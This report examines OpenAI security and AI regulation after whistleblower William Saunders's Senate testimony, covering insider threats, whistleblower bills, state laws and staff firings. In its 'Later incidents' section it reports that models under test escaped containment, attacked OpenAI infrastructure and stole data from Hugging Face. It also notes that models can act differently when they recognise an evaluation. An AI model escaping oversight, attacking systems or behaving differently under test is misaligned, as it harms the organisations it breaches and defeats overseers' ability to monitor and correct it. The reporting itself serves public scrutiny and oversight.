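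These are the right kinds of measures against an insider. But OpenAI published the description nearly four months after Saunders left, so the company could have had serious security gaps while he worked there and good controls by the time of publication.

In its 2025 survey answers, OpenAI referred the Future of Life Institute to the same document. It added that it pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems, has a policy for reporting flaws responsibly, and funds research on protecting AI systems. These programmes do more to keep hackers out than to stop an employee who already has access.

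The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened security further, this time aiming much of the effort at insiders. Employees could discuss some projects only with colleagues who had clearance for them. OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection, used fingerprint scans to control entry to parts of its offices, and blocked unapproved outside connections. It had also hired more security staff.

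The newspaper reported that the effort sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. The changes suggest that employees could previously see and do more, which fits Saunders's account. They don't prove it, because any company would tighten its controls as its models became more valuable.

### Later incidents

OpenAI's security has come under much more scrutiny in 2026, but the incidents involve different risks, which call for different defences.

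| Risk | What happens | What helps to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by insiders | Someone with legitimate access copies the weights | Giving fewer people access and requiring a second person's approval |
| Theft by outsiders | A hacker breaks in and copies the weights | Securing the network and fixing flaws quickly |
| Distillation | A developer trains its own model on another model's answers | Limiting use and checking who the users are |
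| Models acting outside their test environment | A model gets out of a test and acts on other systems | Isolating and monitoring the tests |

Distillation is unrelated to Saunders's claim, because even perfect control over employees' access would not prevent it. A company distils a model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. This produces an approximation of the original without access to its weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models.

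Reports of flaws found by outsiders are more relevant. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that independent researchers found several flaws in OpenAI's security and that the company at first dismissed them. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, adds that the flaws exposed employees' internal messages, source code and ChatGPT users' conversations.

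An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every report seriously and fixes flaws promptly, but needs to improve faster. None of the flaws in the summary exposed model weights. Still, if outsiders could read internal code in 2026, it is easier to believe that insiders could get past access controls in 2023.

The most serious incident came in July 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment, attacked the company's own research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, the AI company where Mitchell was working when she testified. The models stole data from Hugging Face, according to a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), which the subcommittee's Republican chairman also signed.

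This incident supports Saunders's explanation, but it doesn't confirm what he said about theft, because no employee stole anything. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of the Times investigation, which draws on emails its reporters saw. Months before the breach, two employees had told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Saunders had described the same priorities to the Senate two years earlier.

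The breach also raises the question of whether OpenAI would notice a theft. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The House letter criticizes OpenAI for seemingly failing to detect the activity as it happened. An employee copying weights might be just as hard to spot, although OpenAI may well watch its stored weights more closely than its test environments.

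OpenAI has since promised tighter network and access protections across its research systems, regular automated security tests, and better monitoring. The access protections should also make theft by employees harder. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that when OpenAI replayed the breach, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but a new kind of attack would be harder to catch than a replayed one.

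Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September, asking for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped containment and when the company had told its Safety and Security Committee about them. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted an independent audit by METR and Redwood, another AI safety organisation. According to press reports, the auditors had received data on only one week of the models' activity. He didn't ask about the theft of weights, so two years after the hearing he still hadn't publicly followed up on that part of Saunders's testimony.

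According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. They allege that he hid a recording device behind a television in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research and business plans. He is charged with intercepting conversations or attempting to do so.

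凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) reports that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due to begin in January. A judge granted him bail in November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors reply that it is wrong to assume their investigation is over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

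The allegation, if true, would show that an employee was willing to spy on the company, but it differs from what Saunders described because a microphone records conversations and doesn't copy weights. Alfozan also joined OpenAI 17 months after Saunders left, and the access controls may have been quite different by then. OpenAI found the device about two days after it was installed.

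## What did he ask Congress to do, and what has been done?

Saunders asked Congress for a safe way for insiders to report problems, testing by outsiders, an independent oversight body, and requirements that apply only once tests show that a model is dangerous. Congress had enacted none of these by mid-September 2026, when House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. California and New York have passed laws that cover parts of the list.

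The first three take up only a few sentences of Saunders's statement. He raised the fourth when Blumenthal asked whether regulation would hold back innovation.

### Protection for whistleblowers

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal law protecting people who report a danger covers only government employees. Workers at private companies are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing.

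Toner and the Right to Warn letter both pointed out that much of what worries AI workers is legal, because few laws govern AI development. Suppose an engineer learns that her employer is about to release a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. If no law requires the test, she has no violation to report. She could guess that the matter is financial enough for the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect her, but she might lose her job if she is wrong.

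Saunders wanted the law to protect people who report a suspected harm or risk to society, whether or not it breaks a law. He also wanted a point of contact in government, because employees don't know which officials understand AI and have the power to act. Mitchell wanted an agency that a worried employee could call with a hypothetical question. Without one, she said, "it's you and you alone" against a rich company's lawyers.

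Defining which risks should qualify for whistleblower protection is difficult. Any employee who dislikes a product decision could claim protection for leaking company secrets if the definition is loose, but hardly anyone would dare to speak under a strict one. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades, and that courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

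Under the bill, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. A worker whose company retaliated could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay. But employees would still have to find someone in Congress or the Justice Department who understood the problem, so the bill doesn't provide the contact point Saunders described.

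Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. The official text, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists five other sponsors. Three of them (Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar) had taken part in Saunders's hearing, but that doesn't show his testimony led to the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents the bill as a response to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which Vox had exposed at OpenAI four months before the hearing.

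The bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) had found gaps in the original bill, and the amendment would fix one of them by also covering contractors. Without that change, outside evaluators hired to test a model might have no protection, though they are among the people most likely to find something wrong with it.

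### Testing by outsiders

Saunders wanted third parties to test models before and after release. His main reason was OpenAI's habit of setting release dates before deciding what safety work to do. Toner criticized the same habit at several companies in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024).

Her two examples at the hearing were the launch of GPT-4 in India and the launch of GPT-4o. Microsoft bypassed the joint safety board in the first case, while it was preparing for a very big launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before a Google event that it knew might upstage it, and people inside the company later said OpenAI hadn't fully carried out its safety commitments.

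Both examples are about a company rushing or skipping a process, not about anyone missing a dangerous capability, which was what Saunders feared. Toner had left the board before GPT-4o came out, so she was relying on others' reports. The July 2026 breach is stronger evidence, because executives had already put speed ahead of better monitoring.

Testing after release matters because a model's abilities can change once people start building on it. Toner told the senators that developers were already using only a little extra software to turn chatbots into systems that act on their own. A test of the chatbot alone could miss what the larger system can do.

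She proposed that a federal authority license the auditors. Companies could then show confidential information to a few vetted people without publishing it. Saunders said that testers must share their results, but he didn't say with whom. The choice of recipients matters because a detailed account of how a model helps with weapons would be useful to someone trying to build them.

The weak point of outside audits is the tests they rely on. Toner herself wrote that there are no agreed methods for assessing a model's risks, so an outside auditor might only repeat the company's mistakes with more authority. She wanted the government to fund both audits and research on measurement.

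When Saunders testified, OpenAI and Anthropic had just agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Toner welcomed the agreement but said its value would depend on how much access the testers got and when. The agreement was voluntary, as was Altman's promise on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's.

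A mandatory version has made some progress in the House. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that one measure would require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits and report incidents. None of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### An oversight body

Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for an AI law in 2023. It called for licences for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent body to enforce the rules, and transparency duties, including labels on AI-made content. Companies would also be liable for harm their products caused. Saunders endorsed the oversight body and the transparency duties, but his statement didn't mention licences.

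Harris did support licences, and Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked him what good they would do. Harris compared AI developers to doctors and lawyers, who can lose the right to practise if they break their profession's code. When Kennedy asked what the code should contain, Harris said that AI systems shouldn't harm people, discriminate or give damaging advice. Those are reasonable aims, but a regulator couldn't enforce them without much more detail.

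Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, doubted the government could regulate an industry it didn't understand. The government had staffed and run the Manhattan Project itself, whereas private companies employ most of the people who understand AI. Mitchell thought agencies could hire experts, but admitted they would have to compete with million-dollar pay packages. Toner said pay was only part of the problem, because she knew people who wanted government jobs and couldn't get through the hiring process.

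Toner's written list of transparency duties was more specific than Blumenthal's summary of the framework. Her list would require companies to disclose their training data, safety tests, real-world incidents and "internal deployments", meaning their use of models inside the company. The last item looks more important after the July 2026 breach, which began in an internal test.

Blumenthal told the witnesses that he hoped to have the text of a bill "very, very shortly". A year later, in September 2025, he and Hawley introduced a bill narrower than their framework. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release advanced systems without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent oversight. The bill would deliver much of what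 Saunders wanted on testing but put off the decision about an independent regulator.

After the summer's incidents, the two senators pressed their leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Johnson replied to calls for regulation by warning against smothering American innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate proposals, including Hawley's and one from Kennedy, who had been very doubtful about licences two years earlier.

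Democrats were still adding proposals in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers and a Senate framework for "catastrophic" risks.

### Rules that wait for a dangerous capability

Saunders told Blumenthal that developers should test each system for particular dangerous capabilities and face extra requirements only when a system has one. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, a rule might require its developer, before release, to protect it against theft and make sure users can't bypass its restrictions with prompts.

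He wanted lawmakers to write such rules early, because otherwise a company might have billions of dollars invested in a finished system, unresolved safety concerns, and no clear rule about what to do next. Toner called these arrangements "if-then commitments" and cited voluntary versions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, let Altman overrule his safety advisers, a discretion that a law would remove.

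The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on it. But it depends on tests finding the capability, and Saunders had just told the senators that OpenAI might miss one. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that AI models have also started to notice when someone is evaluating them, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The July breach also showed that a requirement starting at release comes too late for a model that escapes during testing, so some safeguards have to be in place before anyone knows the test results.

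### Innovation and China

Blumenthal asked all four witnesses about the common objection that regulation slows innovation and helps foreign competitors. Toner accepted that heavy-handed rules can do this, but said that banks developed better card security when rules made them pay for credit card fraud. Mitchell said that researchers had found ways to guarantee privacy mathematically once they had privacy as a goal. She wanted regulators to set such goals and leave the methods to developers, because rules about methods can backfire. For example, a ban on inferring people's gender could stop a developer from checking whether a model discriminates by gender.

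Saunders thought a disaster would hurt innovation far more than rules would. He compared it to Chernobyl, after which countries cut back on nuclear power. The comparison works well in one respect, because an accident at one plant damaged the whole industry, including operators with good safety records. A careful AI company therefore has a selfish reason to want rules for careless ones. But people who fear overregulation also point to nuclear power, because safety rules made plants slower and more expensive to build. The comparison supports preventing disasters but doesn't show how strict the rules should be.

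Toner told Hawley that China regulated its own AI companies quite heavily, had trouble getting advanced chips, and was scrambling to keep up. Events have since weakened that argument. Only four months later, DeepSeek released a model that competed with OpenAI's, and in September 2026 Trump wrote that President Xi had announced China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Toner also argued that a rule doesn't slow the United States down if it places little burden on developers and makes customers more willing to use AI. That argument doesn't depend on China's position. Third-party tests might meet that condition, but a licensing system with long delays probably wouldn't.

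### SB 1047

Four weeks before the hearing, Saunders backed SB 1047, a California bill that contained much of what he would ask Congress for. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. The bill would also have protected employees who warned the state's attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

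OpenAI opposed the bill. Kwon wrote to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He thought the federal government should set the rules, because separate state laws would create a patchwork.

Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They wrote that the threat of an exodus made little sense because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the EU's AI Act and then stayed. They noted that Congress could override California's law if it ever passed federal rules. They didn't expect it to act, and so far they have been right, since bills in Congress have stalled for two years.

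They also argued that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required. This answers the complaint about cost well, but it understates what the bill would have changed, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise doesn't face a lawsuit from the state. Their charge that OpenAI's objections didn't seem to be "in good faith" is harder to support. A company can sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, even if that also suits its interests.

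Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, twelve days after Saunders testified. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security. His first objection applies less to Saunders's fourth proposal, which would base requirements on what a model can do rather than what it cost.

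### State laws and attempts to override them

Wiener tried again with a milder bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. If-then commitments that were voluntary are now enforceable, but the companies still write them. SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's requirement for outside audits, so a developer only has to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators.

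SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the danger must be "catastrophic", which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Grassley's bill would better protect an employee worried about a smaller disaster.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law also creates an oversight office, which comes closer than anything else in these laws to the independent body Saunders wanted, though it is part of a state agency, the Department of Financial Services. Neither state is known to have acted because of his testimony.

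Some politicians in Washington want to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law, so Congress would have to do that. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

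A national law could be better than two state laws if it contained stronger duties, but Congress might remove the state rules and put little in their place. As of August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, showed only one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That act deals with intimate images published without consent and does not address the risks Saunders described.

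### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

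In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues deny going outside the mandates of their jobs. They write that OpenAI was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was negotiating with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to the people monitoring them. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to end it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she reported this within minutes.

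OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it didn't say what each person had done.

Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The setting could have been meant to hide a leak, or it could have been an ordinary privacy habit. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

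The two accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear, which outsiders can't check without seeing the rules. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Grassley's bill might not have helped the three researchers. It would protect warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or a boss, but this dispute is largely about contact with outside safety organisations, which the Right to Warn letter had asked companies to allow. The researchers now want OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with such groups, and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors.

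On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the case. Casar had already complained that OpenAI's answers on the July breach fell short of the transparency he had requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Their letter asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a firing offence. It also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

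The Democrats also asked that OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models last until independent oversight was in place. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly, and the twenty Democrats, as members of the minority party, had no power to make it do so.
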